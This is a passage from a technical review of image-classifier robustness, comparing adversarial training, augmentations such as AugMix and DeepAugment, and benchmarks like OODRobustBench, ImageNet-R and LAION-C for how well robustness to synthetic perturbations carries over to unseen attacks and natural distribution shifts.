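| L∞, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, 2400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞, 16 and L2, 4800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

A developer who tested only against L∞ would pick the model trained at strength 16, which scored 89.1. That model scored 17 points higher against L∞ than the model trained at strength 4, but almost 5 points lower against unfamiliar attacks and 9 points lower in accuracy on unaltered images. Beyond a certain strength, the training seems to fit the particular attack at the expense of others. L2 training carried over to unfamiliar attacks better than L∞ training did, and adding L∞ to L2 training doubled the computation but raised the mUAR by only 0.2.

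Training without adversarial perturbations can also improve robustness. AugMix raised an ordinary ResNet-50's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing accuracy on unaltered images. The new score is still less than half the best adversarially trained model's, and the score against the JPEG attack stayed at 1.8. But Kang and colleagues are probably right to see AugMix as a useful complement, because adversarial training reduces accuracy so much.

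Robustness to adversarial perturbations may not carry over to ordinary corruptions either. Mu and Gilmer tested three adversarially trained networks on MNIST-C, and each made more than twice as many errors as their ordinary network. One got only 10.4% of brightened digits right, about the same as guessing, compared with 97.3% for the ordinary network. Earlier work had found that adversarial training can teach an MNIST network to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but presumably fails when the whole image gets brighter. The networks differed in design, so adversarial training may not explain all of the extra errors. On CIFAR-10-C, however, adversarial training had improved robustness.

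### A bound on the gap between familiar and unseen perturbations

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked when good results against a training attack guarantee good results against a stronger, unknown one. For an image *x*, let *S*(*x*) be the set of altered versions that the training attack can produce, and *T*(*x*) the larger set that the unknown attack can produce. *T*(*x*) contains everything in *S*(*x*). The adversarial risk of a classifier *f* is its average loss on the worst version of each image:

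*L*<sub>*S*</sub>(*f*) = E<sub>(*x*,*y*)</sub> max<sub>*x*′∈*S*(*x*)</sub> loss(*f*(*x*′), *y*)

*L*<sub>*T*</sub>(*f*) is the same with *T* in place of *S*. During training, developers can measure only the risk on their training images, *L̂*<sub>*S*</sub>(*f*). The difference between this and the risk they care about has two parts:

*L*<sub>*T*</sub> − *L̂*<sub>*S*</sub> = (*L*<sub>*T*</sub> − *L*<sub>*S*</sub>) + (*L*<sub>*S*</sub> − *L̂*<sub>*S*</sub>)

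The left-hand bracket is the drop in robustness due to new perturbations, and the right-hand bracket is the drop due to new images. An ordinary validation split measures only the drop due to new images.

To bound the cost of new perturbations, Dai and colleagues split the classifier into a feature extractor *h* and a final classifier *g*, so that *f*(*x*) = *g*(*h*(*x*)). The variation of the features is the greatest distance between the features of any two altered versions of an image, averaged over images:

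*V*(*h*, *T*) = E<sub>*x*</sub> max<sub>*x*<sub>1</sub>,*x*<sub>2</sub>∈*T*(*x*)</sub> ‖*h*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) − *h*(*x*<sub>2</sub>)‖

The theorem is then

*L*<sub>*T*</sub>(*f*) − *L*<sub>*S*</sub>(*f*) ≤ *ρ* σ *V*(*h*, *T*)

The constant σ limits how much *g* can magnify a difference between features, and *ρ* limits how much the loss can magnify a difference between outputs. The worst image in *S*(*x*) and the worst image in *T*(*x*) both belong to *T*(*x*), so their features differ by at most the variation. Their losses therefore differ by at most *ρ*σ times the variation. If *ρ* and σ are both 1, for example, a model with a loss of 0.5 against the training attack and a variation of 0.4 has a loss of at most 0.9 against the unknown attack.

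A small gap isn't enough to make a model useful. A network that produces the same features for every image has no variation and no gap, but it cannot tell classes apart.

The larger problem is that *V*(*h*, *T*) depends on an attack that the developer doesn't know. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function, *s*, which limits the variation over *T* given the variation over *S*: *V*(*h*, *T*) ≤ *s*(*V*(*h*, *S*)). If such a function exists, reducing the variation over the familiar perturbations also lowers the bound for the unfamiliar ones. They proved that it exists for suitable linear feature extractors and attacks that limit the size of the change. If training uses only unaltered images, *V*(*h*, *S*) is zero for every model, and in general no expansion function exists. For neural networks, they measured both variations in hundreds of saved models and found that a linear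 function of *V*(*h*, *S*) with a fairly small slope was enough to bound *V*(*h*, *T*). This result is encouraging but doesn't prove that the bound holds in general, and they acknowledge that the bound can be too loose to predict the actual loss.

The theory led to a practical method that adds the variation over the training attack to the training loss as a penalty. These results are for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with L2 as the training attack. In the last two columns, an image counts as correct only if the model also withstands the training attack.

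| Accuracy | Unaltered images | Training attack | Unseen attack (StAdv) | All attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| With the variation penalty | 85.2% | 67.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |

The two models score almost the same on the training attack, so you couldn't tell from a perturbed score alone that one of them collapses against StAdv while the other keeps about half of its accuracy. Both models lost almost no accuracy against ReColor, another unseen attack. In other experiments by Dai and colleagues, the penalty reduced accuracy on unaltered images by far more, up to 13 points.

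### Shifting the data and the attack

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with 706 models, nearly all adversarially trained. They changed the data and the attack separately. For the data shifts, they applied the familiar attack to corrupted images and to images from other sources. For the attack shifts, they applied six unseen attacks to the original test images. The table gives the average loss of robustness (accuracy under attack) in percentage points.

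| Training data and attack | Shifted data, familiar attack | Original data, unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 27 | 22 |

Despite these losses, models that did better in the familiar test usually did better on corrupted images too. For the CIFAR-10 models trained against L∞, a straight line fits the relationship almost perfectly (*R*<sup>2</sup> = 0.98):

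robustness on corrupted images = 0.79 × familiar robustness − 4.2

For the four unseen attacks that don't use a limit such as L∞ or L2, the line is flatter and the fit is worse (*R*<sup>2</sup> = 0.62):

robustness to these attacks = 0.37 × familiar robustness + 0.7

An improvement from 50% to 70% in the familiar test is therefore associated with about 16 more points on corrupted images, but only about 7 more against these unseen attacks. The relationship varies even more between individual attacks. Familiar robustness predicts robustness to a stronger L∞ attack very well (*R*<sup>2</sup> = 0.98) and robustness to StAdv hardly at all (*R*<sup>2</sup> = 0.10). Fog is again difficult. On ImageNet, 10 more points of familiar robustness were associated with only about 1 more point in fog.

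Li and colleagues extended such trend lines to a hypothetical model with perfect robustness to familiar attacks. For models trained against L∞ attacks, they predicted an average robustness of 52% against all six unseen attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. These figures are rough extrapolations, since the best CIFAR-10 model reached only 71% in the familiar test, and a new training method might not follow the same trend.

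Some existing methods do better or worse on shifted tests than their results on the familiar test would suggest. One CIFAR-10 model from 2020 ranked 70th on the familiar test, with 53.8% robustness, but third overall when the shifted tests were included. Its robustness to unseen attacks was 46.2%, compared with 35.8% for the model that ranked first on the familiar test. Li and colleagues also found positive effects from additional training data and from Dai and colleagues' variation penalty. A model from 2022 fell from 22nd to 57th because it lost 46 points of robustness under Gaussian noise, when the average loss was 9.

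### Which design choices carry over best

Many developers adapt a pretrained model to a small dataset of their own, which is called fine-tuning. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared combinations of 40 pretrained models, two adversarial training losses and three ways of fine-tuning, on six datasets with roughly 1,000 to 7,000 training images each. All the training used the L∞ attack. Tests on five kinds of images gave 7,200 measurements.

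The best combination used ConvNeXt-base, a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across the whole image), pretrained with labels on a large version of ImageNet. Further training updated all of its parameters over 50 passes through the data, using the TRADES loss, which rewards correct answers on unaltered images and penalises predictions that change when the image is perturbed. Its accuracies across all datasets and tests added up to 19.8 out of a possible 30, an average of 66%.

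The amount of fine-tuning made a large difference. The best total was 7.7 after five passes, and about 9 after 50 passes that updated only the final layer. In both settings, models adversarially trained during pretraining took the top three places, but with full fine-tuning the best of them came ninth. A developer with little computing power should probably start from an adversarially pretrained model, while one who can run full fine-tuning has better options.

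These totals are an imperfect measure of how much robustness carries over. The study describes all five test conditions as unseen, but one consists of unaltered images and another uses the same L∞ limit as the training, though with a stronger set of attacks. Only the L1 attacks, the L2 attacks and a mixture of common corruptions are new types of perturbation, and the corruptions include brightness and contrast changes, which the training augmentations also covered. A combination could therefore rank highly mainly because it does well on familiar images.

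Correlations between the five tests give more direct evidence, because a high correlation means that combinations that do well on one kind of perturbation tend to do well on others. The average correlation was 0.85 among large models and 0.61 among small ones, so a small model's score on a familiar perturbation is a less reliable guide to its scores on others. The average was 0.87 for hybrid networks, which combine convolution with the attention layers used in transformers, and 0.74 for purely convolutional ones. Convolutional networks had the highest scores but the least consistent rankings, so a developer who chooses one has more reason to test it on each held-out type separately.

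## Whether synthetic perturbation scores predict accuracy under natural shifts

Robustness to one synthetic perturbation often carries over only weakly to another. Natural shifts are a harder test because many things can change at once. In 2020, two research groups reached opposite conclusions about whether synthetic scores predict accuracy under natural shifts, mostly because they tested different natural shifts. Their measurements agree fairly well.

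### Little transfer to ImageNetV2

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. The models included 78 with ordinary training, 86 with a robustness treatment such as special augmentation or adversarial training, and 30 trained on much more data than the standard ImageNet training set. One of the natural shifts was ImageNetV2, a dataset that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure as closely as they could.

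Among the models with a treatment or extra data, effective robustness calculated from average accuracy on corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness calculated from accuracy on ImageNetV2. Either score therefore accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. With adversarial attacks in place of corruptions, the correlation was −0.05.

The figure of 0.24 is low partly because effective robustness varied by only about 3 points on ImageNetV2, compared with roughly 25 on corruptions. Sampling error matters a lot over such a small range, so the exact figure probably deserves little weight. The narrow range is the more important result, because it means that treatments that improved effective robustness to corruptions by many points barely improved it on ImageNetV2.

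Only larger and more diverse training data helped across several natural shifts, and it did not help reliably. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points more accurate than expected, and ResNeXt models trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points more accurate than expected. But a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million of Google's images was 0.2 points less accurate than expected. EfficientNet-L2, which also used those Google images, dropped 7.5 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6.

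Taori and colleagues tested averages over many corruptions, and they accept that single corruptions may predict better. For example, accuracy on brightness changes or Gaussian blur correlated more strongly with accuracy on re-collected data sets. Yet models trained on these corruptions had no substantial effective robustness on those data sets. A score on blurred images can therefore help predict accuracy under a natural shift even if training on blurred images doesn't improve that accuracy.

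### Paintings, blurry photographs and French shopfronts

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, objected that existing natural test sets change several things at once in unspecified ways. If a treatment fails on such a set, it's hard to tell which change it failed to handle. They built four data sets that come closer to changing one thing at a time.

| Data set | Contents | What changes |
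|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes | Style and texture |
| Real Blurry Images | 1,000 photographs from Flickr, in 100 ImageNet classes | Blur |
| StreetView StoreFronts | Shopfronts, which the model sorts into 20 types of business | Country, year or camera |
| DeepFashion Remixed | Photographs of clothing | Size, occlusion, viewpoint or zoom |

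StreetView StoreFronts has the clearest controls. All 200,000 training pictures come from the United States, Canada and Mexico, from 2019, and from a new camera system. Each shifted test set changes one of these attributes and keeps the other two. DeepFashion Remixed works the same way. ImageNet-R relies on the fact that the original ImageNet annotators were told to leave out paintings and drawings. This control is looser, since artists may choose different poses and backgrounds from photographers. Real Blurry Images is also loosely controlled. Hendrycks and colleagues found the images by searching for class names together with the word "blurry", and people may take blurry photographs of different things or in worse light.

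These are the error rates of a ResNet-50 trained with different augmentations. The second column covers ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes as ImageNet-R, and the fourth averages over ImageNet-C's four blurs.

| Augmentation | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-R | Synthetic blur | Real Blurry Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | 7.9% | 63.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 62% | 56.9% |
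| Style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% | 61% | 56.7% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45% | 51.7% |

DeepAugment with AugMix reduced the error on ImageNet-R by 10.7 points but hardly changed the error on ordinary photographs, so better general accuracy can't explain the gain. Taori and colleagues analysed the same combination on ImageNet-R and reached the same conclusion, putting its effective robustness at 11.2 points. A synthetic augmentation can therefore help under at least one natural shift.

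Error on synthetic blur predicted well which models would do best on real blur. Across the eight ResNet-50 models in this test that were trained without adversarial training, the two error rates had a correlation of 0.96. But the best combination lowered the error on synthetic blur by 20 points and on real blur by only 7. A developer could use the synthetic score to choose between these models, but would overestimate the improvement on real blur by a factor of about three.

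On the shopfronts, by contrast, none of the four augmentation methods did much to reduce the extra errors on pictures from France. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an error rate of 27.2% on new pictures from the training source, 28.6% with the old camera, about 28% in each of the two earlier years, and 56.7% in France. The increase in error from North America to France was between 28.6 and 29.5 points for all five models. On the French pictures, DeepAugment, which had helped so much on paintings, was 2.4 points worse than ordinary training.

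Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the French result to different architecture and shop design. They found no obvious visual sign of the camera or the year, which may be why changing either did so little harm. They tested only augmentations because they had to delete each copy of the data after 30 days. Larger models or more varied training data might have done better. A human score on the French pictures would also help, because some French shops may be hard for anyone to identify from the front.

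On DeepFashion Remixed, no method had a special benefit under shift either. The best one, pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, raised the average score by 3.2 points both under shift (from 55.1 to 58.3) and on unshifted pictures.

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that synthetic benchmarks are a sound way to measure robustness. Their blur and rendition results support this, but their shopfront results do not. Taori and colleagues concluded more broadly that robustness treatments help little under the natural shifts available at the time. That fits the results on ImageNetV2 and the shopfronts, but not those on ImageNet-R.

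### Does similarity explain the difference?

Mintun and colleagues suggest that transfer to a natural shift, like transfer between synthetic perturbations, depends on how similar the two changes are. This fits most of the results so far. Synthetic blur resembles real blur. DeepAugment and style transfer distort texture, as do paintings and embroidery. No common augmentation reproduces the visual differences between American and French pharmacies, and ImageNetV2 has no single visible change for an augmentation to resemble.

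It also fits a result on video from Taori and colleagues, who tested whether models give correct answers on neighbouring frames that look alike to people. Adversarially trained models, which have learned to ignore very small changes, had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one of the two video sets. They were still not better to use, because their accuracy on the hardest frames was on average 8.5 points lower than that of the models they came from.

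However, it is easy to find explanations after seeing the results. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) allows a slightly stricter test, because some of its synthetic corruptions have a natural counterpart with the same name. The study compared segmentation models, which label every pixel of a picture as road, car, pedestrian and so on. All the models had trained on the same clear street scenes. The study tested them on ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types at severity 3, and on photographs taken in real fog, rain and snow and at night.

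| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation between models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Synthetic frost predicted accuracy in real fog much better than synthetic fog did. The frost program overlays a partly transparent picture of ice on the photograph, and Agnihotri and colleagues suspect that this affects a model in somewhat the same way as fog. Synthetic snow also predicted very well, even though it doesn't look much like real snow. If similarity explains these results, it must be similarity in how the corruptions affect models, which can't be reliably judged from their names or appearance. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) adds that synthetic suites typically group corruptions by benchmark design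 rather than by how images form, so a shared category such as "weather" isn't a reliable sign of similar effects either.

The average of 0.76 does not justify Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that researchers no longer need to collect real photographs of such conditions. Anyone testing a car for fog or night driving would have learned little from the matching synthetic corruption. The correlations also use raw scores, and a model that is better overall will tend to score higher on both tests.

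Mintun and colleagues' measure, minimal sample distance, would test the explanation better, but it's hard to apply to natural shifts because a newly collected photograph has no unaltered original to compare it with. Researchers could compare the average features of the two data sets instead, but the difference would also reflect every change in subject and background. For now, similarity is a plausible explanation that researchers can check properly only where they have pictures of the same scene in both conditions.

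### Suites that cover more categories

The other proposed explanation is that ImageNet-C's average may be a poor summary of overall robustness, because the benchmark has many noises and blurs but few changes of colour or position. Laugros and colleagues used their six corruption categories to test whether broader suites better predict accuracy under natural shifts.

They generated 1,000 random suites for each of several designs, varying the number of categories and the number of corruptions from each. They then measured how much accuracy 21 models lost on each suite and on five natural test sets, and calculated the correlation between the synthetic and natural losses. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and ImageNet-Sketch consists of drawings. The last column gives the correlations for two older suites, ImageNet-C and its companion ImageNet-P, which tests whether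 predictions stay stable over a sequence of slightly altered images. The two figures always appear in the same order, but the source doesn't make clear which suite comes first.

| Natural test set | 6 corruptions from 2 categories | 6 corruptions from 6 categories | 18 corruptions from 6 categories | The two older suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.667 | 0.701 | 0.729 | 0.642, 0.561 |
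| ImageNet-R | 0.635 | 0.678 | 0.707 | 0.565, 0.437 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.651 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.641, 0.511 |
| ObjectNet | 0.695 | 0.757 | 0.796 | 0.807, 0.823 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.691 | 0.751 | 0.785 | 0.857, 0.920 |
| Mean | 0.668 | 0.716 | 0.748 | 0.702, 0.650 |

Drawing six corruptions from six categories instead of two improved the prediction on every natural set. Covering more categories can also make up for having fewer corruptions. Six corruptions from six categories had an average correlation of 0.716, while twelve from four categories had 0.720. When Laugros and colleagues spread twelve corruptions more and more unevenly across all six categories, the average correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680.

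These differences are small for a sample of 21 models. A correlation of 0.75 between 21 pairs of scores has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.89. The comparison between suites is more precise because each suite is tested on the same models, but a different set of models could still change the order of suites with correlations this close.

On ImageNetV2, the older suites predicted better than the broad ones. Laugros and colleagues leave the reason open, but it may be that they measured robustness as the plain drop in accuracy. The drop on ImageNetV2 depends almost entirely on original accuracy, at least for ordinary models, so any suite whose score also follows original accuracy will seem to predict it well. Laugros and colleagues state that their models had comparable accuracy on the original images, but the list includes an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and a ResNeXt pretrained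 on Instagram pictures, and similar models had error rates of 46.2% and 17.8% on unaltered photographs in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests.

This would also explain why the correlation between ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2 is 0.24 in one paper and at least 0.857 in another. Taori and colleagues removed the effect of original accuracy before comparing the two, and Laugros and colleagues did not. Broader suites are probably still worth using, since they did better on the natural shifts that differ most from ordinary photographs. However, the 0.748 figure does not measure the share of synthetic robustness that carries over to natural shifts.

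### Accuracy on the line

The close link between original and shifted accuracy extends well beyond ImageNet. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. They converted each accuracy *p* to its probit, Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Like the logit, the probit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale, the models often fell very close to a straight line. The table gives *R*<sup>2</sup>, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

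| Training data | Shifted test data | *R*<sup>2</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collection | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Worst region, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |
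| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Training a CIFAR-10 model for longer, giving it more images from the same source or changing its hyperparameters moved it along the same linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this happens. Suppose that there are two equally common classes, *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, and that an input *x* with *d* dimensions comes from a normal distribution with mean *y**μ* and the same standard deviation *σ* in every direction. A linear classifier with weights *θ* predicts the sign of *θ*·*x*. The probit of its accuracy is

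*z* = *θ*·*μ* / (*σ*‖*θ*‖)

Now let the shift change the mean to *αμ* + *β*Δ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation to *γσ*. Substituting these into the formula gives the probit of the shifted accuracy:

*z*′ = (*α*/*γ*) *z* + (*β*/*γσ*) · *θ*·Δ / ‖*θ*‖

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, so the last term is close to zero. Without that term, the relationship is a straight line with slope *α*/*γ*, which is the same for every classifier. With *α* = 0.7 and *γ* = 1, classifiers with original accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95% would have shifted accuracies of about 72%, 82% and 87%.

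The argument fails if the shift is related to what the classifier learned, because *θ* and Δ are then not independent. This can happen with an adversary who knows the classifier, or with pretraining data that contain information about the shift. The argument also fails if the shift changes the shape of the distribution and not only its scale. Gaussian noise does this because it adds the same variance in every direction, while natural images vary much more in some directions than in others. Miller and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the noise the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, and *R*<sup>2</sup> rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

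In the version of the model with ordinary Gaussian noise, regularization, which discourages large weights, becomes an effective robustness treatment. So it makes sense that researchers have found many treatments for noise and few for ImageNetV2. But a close linear fit describes only the models used to produce it. The fit for CIFAR-10 fog has an *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.990 here, yet noise training made Yin and colleagues' model much less accurate on fog and only slightly less accurate on unaltered pictures.

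The line is also a warning about correlations between synthetic and natural scores, because original accuracy can produce them by itself. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), a study of language models, therefore uses partial correlations, which first remove the part of each score that original performance predicts. For synthetic score *s*, natural score *n* and original accuracy *o*, the standard formula is

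*r*<sub>*sn*·*o*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*sn*</sub> − *r*<sub>*so*</sub>*r*<sub>*no*</sub>) / √[(1 − *r*<sub>*so*</sub><sup>2</sup>)(1 − *r*<sub>*no*</sub><sup>2</sup>)]

Suppose the synthetic and natural scores have a correlation of 0.80, and each has a correlation of 0.90 with original accuracy. The partial correlation between them, controlling for original accuracy, is then (0.80 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about −0.05. The synthetic score would look like a strong predictor of the natural score but would add almost nothing to a prediction based on original accuracy. Agnihotri and colleagues' 0.76 needs this correction to show how much of it comes from robustness to weather.

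### When higher original accuracy predicts lower accuracy elsewhere

On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, the relationship between models' accuracy on familiar hospitals and their accuracy on a new one does not follow a linear trend. The task is to decide whether an image contains a tumour. The shifted test set comes from a hospital missing from the training data, with its own staining and imaging methods. Among Miller and colleagues' models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy on the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

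In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) retrained only the final layer of ten pretrained networks, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data for each network. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher accuracy on familiar hospitals tended to have lower accuracy on the new one. The pattern became much clearer when they added classifiers they had trained to rely on different features.

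Whether this trade-off is visible depends on which models are compared. When Teney and colleagues kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks on one graph, the trade-off was no longer visible. The models had nearly the same accuracy on the original data, but their accuracy on the new hospital varied widely. The researchers argue that earlier studies missed inverse correlations because those studies compared finished models with different architectures, which often learn similar things. They found inverse correlations on four of five further data sets, including one in which a language model sorts abstracts of scientific papers by subject and the test papers come from a different period.

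Such trade-offs can arise when a feature is helpful in the training data and misleading elsewhere. For example, if most of the tumour images from one hospital have a particular tint, a model that learns the tint will do better there and worse at a hospital with different stains. Developers who use accuracy on the original set to choose a model or decide when to stop training will then tend to choose one that relies on the tint. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also make the correlation negative. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) finds a moon-shaped curve when there are misleading features, so the correlation may be positive among weaker models and disappear or reverse among better ones.

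An average over a natural test set can hide the same problem. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang et al., 2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models on each of several data sets, then searched each shifted test set for the subset of examples on which original and shifted accuracy were most negatively correlated. In one case, models learned from four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether a scan showed any abnormality, and were tested on a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 scans in the fifth collection, but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000 of them.

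The overall correlation can be this positive even though it is negative for 77% of the scans, because large differences in accuracy on the other 23% can outweigh small differences on that subset. Suppose that model A is right on 70% of the subset and 40% of the remaining scans, and that model B, which has the higher original accuracy, is right on 68% and 70%. Model B is then more accurate overall, by 68.5% to 63.1%.

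Because the method searches for negative correlations, it is likely to find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subset with some models and measured the correlation with others. The correlation was still negative, but weaker, when the two groups had entirely different architectures. The most often misclassified examples gave correlations near zero, so the subsets were not simply the hardest examples. The size of the subset varied a lot. On PACS, with sketches as the shifted set, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 250 of 3,929 images.

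It is less clear what the X-rays in the subset have in common. Salaudeen and colleagues report that models with better overall results did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining. But one of these conditions was labeled in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set, a small difference for a doctor to act on. In an early version of the paper, Salaudeen and colleagues concluded that the positive correlation is often an artifact of averaging. They softened this to "can be" in the published abstract, which fits the evidence better.

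A similar change appears in a related task, recognising that a picture belongs to none of the classes a model knows. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 models on this task. Among models up to the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50, about 76%, those with higher original accuracy tended to do better, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level the correlation was −0.08, which is close to no relation. A single correlation over all the models would have suggested that greater accuracy keeps helping.

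Salaudeen and colleagues found no reversal in one group, vision-language models, which learn from captioned pictures and can classify images without any training on the data set in question. On the selected subsets, the correlation between these models' original and shifted accuracy was between 0.62 and 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign of robustness. Neither the original nor the shifted images came from the models' known training data, so "original" may mean little for them. Many of the data sets are also public, so the models may have trained on both the original and the shifted images.

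## When pretraining data already contains the test perturbations

When a model is pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images, the list of augmentations used in training doesn't reliably show which perturbations are new to it. The pretraining images may include motion blur even if the list doesn't, so an apparent hold-out score may measure performance on a perturbation the model has already seen.

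Often only a model's developer can check whether its pretraining data contains the test perturbations. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned to match 400 million images with their captions. It can classify a photograph without training on ImageNet's labels by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a school bus". *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out that OpenAI has not made the images public, so outsiders have to rely on the company's own analysis of their overlap with test sets. Much independent research uses versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images. Researchers can check this data, but it is difficult because the images aren't labeled for blur or noise.

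### Six distortions meant to be rare on the web

In *LAION-C*, Li and colleagues tried to get around this problem with distortions so artificial that few web images would contain them.

| Distortion | Change to the photograph |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small photographs of similar average colour replace each tile |
| Vertical lines | Short, bent line segments redraw the picture in its own colours |
| Glitched | Regions slide sideways and the colour channels separate |
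| Luminance checkerboard | Neighbouring squares become much lighter or darker |
| Geometric shapes | 150 to 1,000 overlapping circles, stars and squares cover the picture |
| Stickers | 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs cover the picture |

Each distortion has five levels. Li and colleagues applied them to 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs in 16 broad classes, which gave 131,040 images. They tested 58 vision models on LAION-C. They also asked two multimodal models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, questions about a sample of the images.

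### How unfamiliar the distortions are

Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. For one of these, they searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital damage. Such a search can show that a corruption is present in the training data, but not how common it is or that some other distortion is absent. They describe the search only for ImageNet-C's corruptions. Some of LAION-C's distortions probably occur on the web too, since photo mosaics are popular and the glitch distortion is based on a public program for making pictures look glitchy.

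Their second argument is that models would do better on LAION-C if they had trained on its distortions. When they reduced ImageNet-C to the same 16 classes, models' accuracy levelled off, while on LAION-C it still varied widely. But Li and colleagues set the strengths so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would be guessing at the highest level. The geometric shapes hide 62% of the object at the mildest level and 93% at the strongest, which would be hard even for a model that had trained on thousands of such pictures. Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem with ImageNet-C-bar by matching difficulty on a baseline model, which was not done for LAION-C.

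The third kind of evidence is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a neural network computes for two sets of images. If the features have means *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> and covariance matrices Σ<sub>1</sub> and Σ<sub>2</sub>, then

FID = ‖*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>2</sub>‖<sup>2</sup> + tr( Σ<sub>1</sub> + Σ<sub>2</sub> − 2(Σ<sub>1</sub>Σ<sub>2</sub>)<sup>1/2</sup> )

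With features from a CLIP model, the FID from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This is better evidence than difficulty because it compares the test images with the training images directly. However, FID compares only the mean and covariance of each set's features. If one LAION image in a thousand looked like a LAION-C mosaic, a model would have trained on 400,000 of them, but the mean and covariance would hardly change. Mintun and colleagues' results with mixtures of noise and blur suggest that rare examples can be enough to make a model robust. The distances are therefore fairly good evidence that LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is, but they don't establish that its distortions are new to any particular model.

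Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H, a large vision transformer pretrained on two billion LAION images, to test whether the distorted pictures still contain enough information to classify. They used more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the six distortions. Accuracy on mosaics rose from 45.2% to 80.6%, so the task is mostly solvable. A model that had already learned to handle mosaics would presumably have gained less. By the same reasoning, the luminance checkerboard may be the least novel of the six, since accuracy on it was already 88.2% and rose only to 97.8%.

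### People against models

Nineteen students also took the test, in a darkened room. Each picture stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds, and the students then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each student classified 600 pictures, for a total of 11,400 trials, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The table compares the students with a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, with ViT-H, and with EVA-G, the model with the highest average.

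| Accuracy | ResNet-50 | ViT-H | ViT-H, fine-tuned | EVA-G | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0% | 45.2% | 80.6% | 48.8% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Vertical lines | 18.8% | 51.2% | 93.6% | 53.6% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
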